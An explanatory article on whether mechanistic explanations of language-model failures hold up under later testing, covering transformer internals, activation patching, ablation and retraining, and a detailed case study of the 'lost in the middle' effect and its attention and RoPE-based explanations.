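# How often mechanistic explanations of language-model failures survive later scrutiny

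## What a mechanistic explanation claims and what it means for one to survive

A language model is a program that continues a prompt by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next piece of text, selecting one and appending it. Language models make some errors regularly enough to measure. For example, they miss a fact in the middle of a long prompt, miscount the letters in a word, or favor the first answer in a list. A behavioral failure is an error that recurs under known conditions. A mechanistic explanation of the failure names a part or property of the model and states the steps by which it produces the error.

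*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws on the philosophy of science to define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organized so as to produce a phenomenon. The statement that language models miss facts in the middle of a prompt describes a regularity. It becomes a mechanistic explanation if we add that this happens because the models' attention heads give the middle positions little weight, which specifies entities (the heads), an activity (the weighting) and an order of events. Engineers can use such an explanation to decide where to intervene, which the paper counts as a key virtue. Interventions also test the explanation, because if the heads are responsible, changing them should change the failure. An explanation survives to the extent that this happens when other people try it.

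### One prompt through a transformer

These explanations are nearly always about parts of the transformer, a type of network design. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the decoder-only transformer, the variant that most text generators use. Its workings are easiest to follow on a short prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".

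A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, so the network receives numbers rather than letters. Suppose it produces five tokens here: "The", "Col", "osseum", "is", "in". Another tokenizer might keep "Colosseum" whole, and the difference can matter. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "dogs". A model that receives "dog" and "s" can reuse what it has learned about "dog", whereas the single token "dogs" combines the animal and the plural. Each token number then selects a row of the embedding table. Each row is a learned vector, a long list of numbers, and from here on every position in the prompt holds a vector.

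These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feedforward block. Information moves between positions only in the attention block, which consists of several attention heads working side by side. For every position, a head multiplies the vector by learned matrices to get three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. It scores position j for position i by the dot product of i's query with j's key, and a function named softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

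aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d), with the sum running over all positions l ≤ i

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j. The head's output at position i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose the scaled scores at "in" are 0, 1, 3, 0 and 1 for the five tokens. Their exponentials are 1, 2.7, 20.1, 1 and 2.7, which add up to 27.5, so the weight on "osseum" is 20.1 / 27.5 = 0.73. A large weight can still have a small effect if the value vector it multiplies is very short.

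The sum stops at l = i because the causal mask blocks attention to later positions. The whole text is present at once during training, so without the mask a position could see the next token, which it is supposed to predict. Vaswani and colleagues therefore set the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later positions get no weight. In the example, "osseum" can draw on "The", "Col" and itself but not on "in". The mask also makes attention asymmetric even before training, because every position can attend to the first token but only the last position can attend to the last token.

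Apart from the mask, nothing in the formula depends on word order. If two earlier tokens trade places, their weights trade places with them. Models need some positional encoding to repair this, and Vaswani and colleagues added to each embedding a vector of sines and cosines computed from its position. A later method, rotary position embedding or RoPE, is now a core component of transformers for language and vision, according to Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) states the consequence in one line of algebra. If Mₘ is the rotation for position m, then

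(Mₘ q)·(Mₙ k) = q·(Mₙ₋ₘ k)

The two absolute positions cancel, leaving only the distance n − m. With a rotation of 10 degrees per position, a query at position 5 turns by 50 degrees and a key at position 3 by 30, a difference of 20 degrees. If both tokens move a thousand positions later, the difference is still 20 degrees. Different pairs of dimensions rotate at different speeds.

The network adds the attention block's output to the vector at each position. The path that carries the old vector around the block is called the residual connection. The feedforward block then processes each position separately, through a large set of neurons, and the network adds that output too. By the last layer, the vector at "in" is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the contributions of every head and every feedforward block. A final matrix turns this sum into a score, called a logit, for each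 token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If "Rome" has a logit of 7 and "Paris" a logit of 4, the difference of 3 makes "Rome" e³, or about 20, times as probable. Many of the experiments on failures measure their effects in such logit differences.

### Four claims that share one sentence

"This attention head causes that error" can express any of four claims. The existence claim is that the failure is real and measurable. The correlation claim is that something about the component varies with the failure. The intervention claim is that changing the component changes how often the model fails. The strongest, the main-cause claim, is that the component accounts for more of the failure than anything else does, in the models people actually use.

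An invented example shows how much these claims can differ. Suppose a model tends to ignore the word "not". Asked which of four animals is not a mammal, it often picks a mammal. It gets 30% of such questions wrong, against 6% of matched questions without the negation, so the failure exists. Researchers find that the attention weight on "not" in one layer 14 head correlates with accuracy, averaging 0.40 when the model answers correctly and 0.05 when it errs. When they force the weight up to 0.40 on every question, the error rate drops from 30% to 24%, so the intervention claim also holds. They publish a paper that names the head as the reason language models ignore negation.

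A second group then trains a new copy of the model on text with many more negated questions, changing nothing else. The error rate is 13%, although the head's weight on "not" barely changes. The group also finds that three deployed models from other companies ignore "not" about as often as the original model, and that raising the weight in their most similar heads has no effect. Of the 24 percentage points that negation adds to the error rate, the head accounted for 6 and the training text for 17. The claim that the head is the main cause is false, although every measurement in the first paper was correct.

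Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers often make this kind of slip, drawing causal conclusions stronger than their evidence. They sort the evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a layer's activations (the numbers the network computes there) predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because earlier layers might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and refusal. If editing the activations changes refusal, the researcher may say so for the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues hold that even this does not justify calling the edited part *the* refusal mechanism, or expecting the result to hold for new kinds of attack.

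### What each tool can show

Researchers have four main tools for testing such claims, and some can test claims further up this sequence than others. The weakest is the probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property of the input from the model's activations. To probe for sentiment, for example, a researcher runs positive and negative sentences through the model, records the activations at one layer, trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart, and checks it on sentences held back from training. A good score can mislead because the classifier may have learned the task by itself, so some researchers compare it with a classifier trained on randomized data. Ferrando and colleagues stress that even a good score without this problem is no evidence that the model uses the information. Probes can therefore test only the correlation claim. In the negation case, a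 probe might detect "not" almost perfectly in the same runs where the model ignores it.

Ablation tests the intervention claim. The researcher removes a component's contribution, either by setting its activations to zero or by replacing them with their average over many inputs, and observes how the model's performance changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, find the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Both methods are imprecise. While the model processes "The Colosseum is in", for example, its activations carry the information that the sentence is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component hurts performance if the component matters for *any* of these, so the drop in performance alone does not show which one it matters for.

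Activation patching is more selective, because the researcher replaces an activation with one from a second, chosen prompt. Patching from "The Louvre is in" tests which parts handle the landmark; patching from an Italian version of the sentence tests which parts handle the language. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs. The clean run uses "The Eiffel Tower is in", to which the answer is "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in". The patched run uses the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's activation overwritten by the saved clean one. Let LD be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalized patching score is then

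score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose LD is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run. The score is (0.5 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.5, so the component restores half of the difference between the two prompts. A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behavior. In this example the patch also flips the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", which is now about 1.6 times as probable as "Rome". If the clean and corrupted values had been 1 and −5, the same score would have left "Rome" far more probable, so a reader needs the raw values as well as the score.

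Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out, and a score of 1 means different things in different papers. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a score of 1 represents the gain from restoring the correct activation at the last token after every remaining layer, and a negative score means movement toward the wrong answer.

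The direction of a patch also determines what it tests. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behavior, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that neither result implies the other. If the output needs both A and B, restoring A alone doesn't recover it, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either component is enough, restoring A recovers the output, but corrupting A has no visible effect because B still produces it. In both directions, the result holds only for the prompts tested. Patching also shares other defects with ablation and probing that have misled careful researchers.

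Unlike these three tools, controlled retraining changes how the model is made. Researchers train several models that differ only in the suspected cause and compare how they fail. *TokSuite* is a good example. Comparing two released models, such as Qwen 3 and Llama 3, cannot isolate the effect of the tokenizer, because the two also differ in training data, training time and architecture. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models of about one billion parameters, each with a different tokenizer, on the same mixture of text in five languages and for the same 100,000 steps. They also gave any token shared between two vocabularies the same starting vector in both models. Differences in how the 14 models handle typing errors or odd Unicode characters are therefore fairly strong evidence of the tokenizer's effect.

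The objection has some force, because it is hard to train models that differ only in the tokenizer. Each of the 14 models was trained on about 100 billion tokens, but tokenizers pack different amounts of text into a token. The model with the byte-level ByT5 tokenizer was trained on about 100 gigabytes of text, and the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer on 471. Altıntaş and colleagues judged unequal text a smaller problem than unequal token counts, and trained four more models on equal amounts of text as a check. Training every model on the same text leaves other differences. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) examined models trained on the same documents in the same order with 85 different tokenizers. Their training tokens ranged from 9.0 to 10.5 billion, and their parameter counts from 0.98 to 1.60 billion, since a larger vocabulary needs a larger embedding table.

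The metric used to compare models can also favor one over another. Many papers compare models with different tokenizers by bits per byte, the model's prediction loss divided by the length of the text in bytes, on the assumption that it favors no tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo computed it for untrained models, which should all score the same if that is true. On English web text, models with a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens scored best.

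Retraining can also show that only part of a named cause is responsible for a failure. A tokenizer determines both the units a model reads and the units it must write at each step. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) separated the two in an experiment on numeric reasoning by splitting numbers one way in the input and another way in the output. Differences in performance depended on how the output was split and hardly at all on how the input was split. This narrowed the explanation from the tokenizer as a whole to the units in which the model must produce its answer, which made it more useful.

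Of the four tools, controlled retraining comes closest to establishing the main-cause claim, but usually only for small models, because few researchers can retrain a commercial model with one factor changed. A convincing case for a cause in deployed models therefore tends to need both retraining at an affordable size and interventions on the large models themselves.

### Confirmed, refined, refuted, unresolved

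A later test of an explanation can lead to one of four verdicts. The table gives the rule for each verdict and the result that would produce it in the invented example of the negation head.

| Verdict | Rule | The negation head |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Researchers changed the named cause, and the failure changed as predicted, across the models and tasks for which the explanation was put forward | Raising the head's weight removes most of the 24 extra points, in the deployed models as well |
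| Refined | The cause passed its test, but only for part of the failure or in a narrower range | The case as told: 6 of 24 points, in one model |
| Refuted | The cause failed decisive tests and passed none | Raising the weight leaves the error rate at 30% everywhere |
| Unresolved | No test has separated the cause from its rivals, or sound tests disagree | Researchers have measured only the correlation |

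A verdict applies to the claim as its proposers stated it. The same data that narrowed the claim "this head is why language models ignore negation" would have confirmed the claim "in this model, this head contributes to the neglect of negation." Cautious authors will therefore score better than bold ones who made the same discovery. The survival rate also depends on whether refined explanations count as survivors. A strict count includes only confirmed explanations, a lenient count includes refined ones as well, and the two can differ widely.

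Refining an explanation sometimes takes several papers. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study, in 2025, found each of them partly right. The first two had used such different methods that nobody could compare their results directly. Someone who had read only one of them would have had little reason to doubt its explanation.

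### Working remedies and vanishing failures

A repair can succeed even when the diagnosis behind it is wrong, as the history of batch normalization shows. The technique rescales the inputs to a network's layers during training, which makes training faster and more stable. Its inventors thought it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in each layer's inputs as the layers before it learn. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested this explanation on an image-recognition network by adding random noise after the rescaling, with a different distribution at every step. The noise made the layers' inputs less steady than in a network without batch normalization, yet training went almost as well as with the ordinary technique and much better than without it. Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that the technique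 smooths the surface on which training searches for a solution.

Something similar happened with stored facts in language models. An editing method named ROME rewrites single facts by altering the weights of one feedforward block. Its designers chose the block partly by using a form of activation patching that seemed to show where facts are stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the patching and editing results for each of 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. The edits scored 99% on average at the recommended layer and above 96% at every other layer tried except the last. But how strongly patching tied a fact to a layer was almost unrelated to whether an edit there succeeded. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the patching result raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues do not deny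 that patching reveals something about how the model handles facts, but their result means that a successful edit at a layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

A failure can also disappear before anyone has established its cause. Suppose the next version of the negation model gets only 7% of the negated questions wrong. Its developer will typically have changed the training text, the size, the tokenizer and perhaps the positional encoding all at once, so the improvement doesn't show which explanation of the failure is right. It also doesn't refute the original explanation, which was about the old model. That explanation stays unresolved until somebody tests it on the old model. If the weights are downloadable, researchers can do this for years, though they have less reason to as the failure becomes rarer. If the old model ran only on its developer's servers and has since been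 withdrawn, outside researchers can no longer run the test.

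## Lost in the middle: the effect, and its explanation by attention weights and distance decay

The best-known failure of language models on long prompts is called "lost in the middle". Models use a fact less reliably when it is in the middle of the prompt than when it is at either end. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect in six models. Four of them, two versions each of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 1.3, ran only on their developers' servers, so outsiders could not examine their internals. Later explanations therefore rest on experiments with open models, most of which have about seven billion parameters.

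### The measurements of 2023

The main task was question answering over several documents. Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that a Wikipedia paragraph answers. They put that paragraph among 9, 19 or 29 distractors, the passages without the answer that a search system ranked most relevant, and varied its position. A model's answer counted as correct if it contained any accepted answer. For comparison, they tested each model with no documents and with the right document alone. The table gives four models' percentage accuracy with 20 documents. The two long-context versions of the closed models scored almost the same as the standard ones.

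| Model | No documents | Answer in 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Right document alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude 1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with the answer in the tenth document than with no documents. The other three model families in the table scored between 7 and 21 points higher with documents than without, even at their worst positions. The depth of the U-shaped curve ranges from 22 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo to between 4 and 5 for Claude and MPT. LongChat's scores mostly fall as the answer moves later, with a small rise at the end.

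A second task required almost no understanding of language. The prompt listed 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the partner of a given one. Claude was almost perfect, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list. With 300 pairs, the accuracy of the long-context GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at its worst position. The same model scored 100% when the prompt named the wanted identifier before the list as well as after it. But repeating the question this way hardly changed how accuracy varied with position in question answering, which suggests that models fail at the two tasks for somewhat different reasons.

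Liu and colleagues also ruled out some simple explanations. The U-shaped curve remained when they used random Wikipedia passages as distractors, and when they shuffled the distractors and told the model they were in random order. The curve did depend on model size, with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 favoring only the end of the prompt and the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions favoring both ends.

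### How much of the effect remains

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the position of a whole task instead of a fact. They placed a grade-school math problem in the middle or at the end of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of filler. The filler was other math problems with worked solutions, other math problems without solutions, or unrelated encyclopedia and news text. They ran 50 problems per condition on nine models from five developers, all Chinese. Four of the models were flagship releases at the time.

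The table's first two columns of numbers give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moves from the end to the middle of worked solutions. The other four give the accuracy in percent at 8,000 tokens for different placements, using the filler that lowered each model's accuracy most, which was worked solutions for Qwen and unanswered problems for the rest.

| Model | Change at 8K | Change at 64K | End | Middle | Twice in the middle | Middle and end |
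|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −86 | −94 | 90 | 4 | 4 | 94 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −12 | −88 | 98 | 22 | 70 | 98 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −32 | 100 | 44 | 68 | 100 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −12 | −34 | 90 | 64 | 74 | 92 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | +2 | 100 | 64 | 86 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 94 | 80 | 94 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −4 | 100 | 68 | 72 | 96 |
| Kimi k2.5 | +4 | −6 | 94 | 40 | 92 | 96 |
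| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | +2 | 98 | 78 | 84 | 98 |

With worked solutions as filler, the weakness has nearly disappeared in three of the four newest models, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro has much less of it than its predecessor. Only drops of 32 points or more are statistically reliable, since a sample of 50 leaves an uncertainty of up to 14 points either way. With unanswered problems as filler, the four newest models lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the model and the length. Unrelated prose, taken from news and encyclopedia text, did almost no harm at 8,000 tokens to any of the five older models, the only ones for which the study reports this condition. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash lost 88 points with worked solutions and none with the unrelated prose. Qwen was the clear exception, losing about 30 points even with the unrelated prose.

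Putting a task in the middle of the prompt therefore hurts accuracy mainly when the surrounding text competes with it. The older models' errors support this. When the problem was in the middle, 76% of their wrong answers matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end.

The duplicates show that the models could solve these problems despite the filler. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy at the end brought all nine models within 4 points of their end-position accuracy. At 64,000 tokens, Qwen and GLM-4.7-FlashX were still 10 and 12 points below it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues warn against inferring a mechanism from this, because the extra copy makes the task more recent, more frequent and more conspicuous, and a model could reach the same score by ignoring the copy in the middle. The condition with two mid-prompt copies is more informative because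 it adds repetition without recency. It raised Kimi k2.5 from 40% to 92% and did nothing for Qwen, so the same symptom may have different causes in different models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues also concede that when the target problem sits among other unanswered problems, the drop may be ordinary confusion between similar questions.

The study never put the task at the start, so it tested only half of the U, and evidence on the other half is mixed. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, placed facts at six depths. Models generally did best with facts near the end of the prompt, and in long prompts they often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start. In *MGAL* (2026), Li, Xu and colleagues asked 12 models, including GPT-5, to pick the sentence missing from a long United Nations report. Errors were most frequent for gaps near the beginning and declined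 toward the end. These results support an advantage for the end more consistently than one for the start, and they conflict with any explanation that predicts a U for every model and task.

### The explanation by attention weights

The most direct explanation is that attention heads give more weight to the two ends of the prompt regardless of content, so a fact in the middle contributes little to the answer. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) developed this explanation in *Found in the Middle*, using a version of the open chat model Vicuna-7B that accepts 16,000 tokens. They gave the model 20 documents and examined the questions it got wrong when the right document was tenth. Its answers shared more distinctive words with the first document than with any other, even after they shuffled the order. They then averaged the attention weights over each document's tokens and over all layers and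 heads. The averages formed a U shape across document positions, which also persisted after shuffling. In 74% of the errors, the document that the answer most resembled was in the half of the documents that received more attention.

That much is correlation, as Hsieh and colleagues say themselves. To get to an intervention, they first needed a way to separate the part of attention that is due to position from the part that is due to content. They assumed that the two simply add up. For a document x at place k,

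Attn(x, k) = rel(x) + bias(k) + noise

where rel is the document's relevance to the question and bias depends on the place alone. The assumption has testable consequences. If one document gets more attention in third place than in eighth, every other document should too, and this held for 83% of the pairs they checked. If one document gets more attention than another in some place, it should do so in every place, which held for 72%. Coin tosses would give 50% in both cases. The attention gap between two documents should also be the same size wherever the pair stands, and the rank correlation between gaps measured in two places was 0.76. The additive model is thus a fair approximation for Vicuna, with a good deal left over.

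The correction, which they call calibration, starts with a dummy document that has the same relevance everywhere. The researchers put it in each place in turn and record its attention. They subtract this from the attention that the real document receives in the same place, and the bias term cancels:

Attn(x, k) − Attn(dummy, k) = rel(x) − rel(dummy), apart from noise

Suppose three documents receive attention of 0.050, 0.030 and 0.045, and the dummy document receives 0.042, 0.012 and 0.040 in the same places. The differences are 0.008, 0.018 and 0.005, so the middle document moves from last to first. A softmax turns these estimates of relevance into target shares of attention. The method then scales the attention weights within each document to match its target share, keeping the total over all documents unchanged. It requires an extra run of the model for every place in the list.

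With 20 documents and the right one in the middle, calibrated attention ranked it among the top three for 68% of questions, compared with 21% for raw attention and 15% expected from chance. When Hsieh and colleagues applied the corrected weights while the models wrote their answers, accuracy with the right document in the middle rose by 6 to 15 points across two 7-billion-parameter models and two sets of questions.

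### Does a successful correction identify the cause?

The calibration experiment supports the intervention claim, since changing the attention weights changed how often the models failed. It gives weaker support to the claim that position bias in attention is the main cause, because the calibration subtracts the bias but its softmax can also concentrate attention on whichever document looks most relevant. That concentration alone might help a model with no position bias. The results hint at this, because calibration improved accuracy in 22 of the 24 combinations of model, task and position, including most of those with the right document at the start or the end, where removing the bias should remove an advantage. A cleaner experiment would subtract the bias without adding concentration, or add a U-shaped bias to a model that lacks one and see whether the failure appears.

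*Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related prediction about attention sorting, an older remedy that measures how much attention each document receives, moves the most-attended documents to the end of the prompt, and repeats the process several times. If the repetitions are necessary only because position bias distorts the measurements, a single round with the bias removed should do as well as five. An automated research system designed and ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper, which the human authors reviewed. The table gives accuracy in percent on prompts of about 28,000 tokens.

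| Model | No sorting | One round | One round, bias removed | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | 72.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k | 35.8 | 47.2 | 55.8 | 70.7 |

The correction changed nothing on the first model. On the second, which strongly favors recent text, it closed 37% of the gap between one round and five. Tang and colleagues tuned the correction on the same questions they report, which should inflate its results, so the shortfall is probably real. Their experiment used attention only to rank documents and did not change the attention weights, so it does not contradict the gains from calibration.

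The first model's results do not fit well with the explanation that the model fails because it attends more to the wrong documents. Sorting the documents once by raw attention, from least to most, put the right one at place 164.9 of about 166 on average. The model was therefore already giving that document nearly the most attention of any, yet it missed more than a quarter of the answers when the documents were not sorted. The right document's share of attention may still have been small compared with that of the others combined.

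Stronger evidence for attention as a cause comes from a different kind of model, the dense retriever, which compresses a passage into a single vector for search. Early sentences tend to dominate that vector. The vector comes from one token, and an existing correction forces this token to spread its attention evenly over the passage. Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval*, varied the strength of the correction. In the retriever bge-m3, search quality on a 100-point scale was 88.8 for questions about the beginning of a passage, 78.4 for the middle and 71.9 for the end. Full equalization in the upper half of the layers changed these scores to 75.0, 78.7 and 77.6. This removed most of the position bias, but the score fell by about 14 points for the beginning and rose by only about 6 for the end.

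A half-strength version, which also did not change the designated token's attention to itself, gave 86.2, 80.1 and 76.2. Michail and colleagues then applied one moderate setting to a benchmark in ten languages, where it reduced sensitivity to position by up to 43%. The distribution of attention therefore drives the bias in these retrievers. Equalizing attention does not necessarily improve retrieval, though, perhaps because the rest of the network learned to work with uneven attention. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to text generators, since the retrievers favor the beginning and do not show the U-shaped pattern.

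The additive model also fits the 2026 results on filler fairly well. In that model, a task in the middle of the prompt can still receive more attention than irrelevant prose, despite the handicap of its position, because the prose has a low relevance term. Similar problems have a high relevance term, so they can receive more attention than the task. Nobody has checked this by measuring attention in the models tested, though.

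The verdict on the attention-weight explanation is *refined*. Changing the weights changes the failure in small open models, but correcting them has not fully fixed it in some settings, and nobody has tested the explanation on the closed models in which the failure first drew notice. The explanation also leaves open why attention is U-shaped. Hsieh and colleagues list the training text, the architecture and the optimization process as possible causes.

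### The explanation by distance decay

One possible architectural cause is RoPE, which encodes a token's position by rotating its query and key. Another paper titled *Found in the Middle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual explanation, which is that RoPE makes attention scores shrink as the distance between two tokens grows, favoring the end of the prompt. The first tokens attract attention for other reasons, including the causal mask, while tokens in the middle have neither advantage.

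The idea that RoPE causes such a decay goes back to its inventors, who offered it as an argument for the method. It is easiest to see when the query and the key are identical. Of the d/2 pairs of numbers that RoPE rotates, pair number k turns by gₖ radians per token, where gₖ = 10000^(−2(k−1)/d). The first pair turns by one radian per token, and the last by roughly a ten-thousandth. If every pair has length 1, the score at distance r is

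score(r) = cos(r·g₁) + cos(r·g₂) + … + cos(r·g_{d/2})

At distance 0 every cosine is 1 and the score is at its maximum. As the distance grows, the cosines of the fast pairs move away from 1 and begin to cancel, and later those of the slower pairs do too. With d = 8 there are four pairs, which turn by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token. The score is 4 at distance 0, 1.7 at distance 10, 1.6 at 100 and 1.1 at 1,000.

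For vectors that are not identical, the usual argument is an inequality, which *CoMemo* (2025), a paper on vision-language models, spells out. Treat each pair as a complex number, let hᵢ be the product of the query's pair i with the conjugate of the key's, and let Sᵢ be the sum of the first i rotations at distance r. Then

|score(r)| ≤ max |hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ| · Σ |Sᵢ₊₁|

At long distances the rotations point in scattered directions, so their sums tend to be smaller and the right-hand side falls. But the right-hand side is only an upper bound, so a score well below it can still rise with distance. And because it bounds the score's absolute value, a strongly negative score would have to rise toward zero as the bound fell, which would give the distant token more attention.

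Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, showed that the decay depends on the query and key being aligned to begin with. If their entries are independent random draws from a normal distribution, rotating the key yields another random vector of the same kind, still independent of the query, so the expected score is zero at every distance. Vectors that start out misaligned can even become aligned as the distance grows. If a pair turns by 0.01 radians per token, and the key starts one radian from the query and turns toward it, the cosine rises from 0.54 at distance 0 to 1 at distance 100.

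Barbero and colleagues also proved that for any query and any chosen distance there is a key whose score peaks at exactly that distance. That key is the query itself, rotated in advance by the amount that RoPE will undo over that distance. Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, appears to use almost this construction in heads that attend only to the previous token, and those heads rely on the fastest pairs. In most other heads of Gemma, the slowest pairs have the longest vectors and so the most influence on the score. The slowest pair of all needs about 10,000 tokens to turn by one radian, so it turns by only about 0.3 radians over a prompt of 3,000 tokens, roughly the length of the 20-document prompts of 2023. Barbero and colleagues found a similar reliance on slow pairs in Llama 3.1 8B.

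Later theoretical work also finds that any decay is conditional. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derives a decay for slowly rotating pairs, but it is much weaker than the decay from an encoding that directly penalizes distance, and over several layers the causal mask works against it. According to *LLM Biases* (2026), RoPE in its general form can favor nearby or distant positions, depending on the content of the queries and keys. Even in the aligned case, the score does not fall steadily with distance. The four-pair score above is 2.0 at distance 3 and 3.8 at distance 6. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) lists this among the known failures of RoPE as "position inversion", in which the same query and key score higher far apart than close together.

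The original measurements already showed that the effect can occur without RoPE. MPT-30B-Instruct uses ALiBi instead, and its accuracy still formed a shallow U. However, ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, so this result does not show that the effect can occur without distance decay.

Later papers still repeat the decay account. Ten months after the rebuttal, *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) described a preference for recent tokens as inherent in RoPE, and *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) treats the long-term decay as established.

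### What re-scaled positions show

The most practical argument for the decay account is that remedies based on it work. Zhang, Chen and colleagues divided every position number by a constant before the rotation. With a divisor of 2, a token 1,000 places away is rotated as if it were 500 away, which should reduce any decay. Their full method, Ms-PoE, needs no training and gives each attention head its own divisor between 1.2 and 1.8. Heads that already attend to several separate places in the prompt get smaller divisors, and heads that attend mostly to the beginning and end get larger ones. The table shows Vicuna-7B's accuracy, in percent, with ten documents.

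| Positions divided by | Answer at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.0 | 51.0 | 68.0 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 64.0 | 57.4 | 64.8 |
| 1.5 | 65.2 | 60.0 | 64.0 |
| 2 | 61.5 | 59.0 | 62.5 |
| 2.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| 1.2 to 1.8, matched to heads | 65.6 | 63.0 | 67.2 |
| 1.2 to 1.8, at random | 64.5 | 55.0 | 65.5 |

The decay account predicts some of these results. Stretching the positions with a divisor of 0.5 shifts the model's preference toward the end, and strong compression shifts it toward the start. On the task with random identifiers, when the wanted pair was 30th of 50, accuracy rose from 8% to 61% with a uniform divisor and to 75% with Ms-PoE. The intermediate step also has some support. *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling* (2026) reports that attention to the middle third of a prompt increased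 with the divisor in Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B.

Other rows fit the decay explanation badly. If decay were the obstacle, more compression should keep improving accuracy in the middle, but accuracy there peaks at a divisor of 1.5 and is back at its original level by 2.5. Zhang, Chen and colleagues reasonably reply that strong compression does its own damage by producing fractional positions that the model never saw in training. The last two rows are harder to reconcile with decay. Both use the same range of divisors, so they reduce the supposed decay by the same amount on average, yet matching the divisors to the heads raises accuracy in the middle by 5.6 points, while assigning them at random lowers it by 2.4. Most of the benefit in question answering therefore depends on which heads the method disturbs and which it leaves nearly alone, and a general decay with distance does not explain that.

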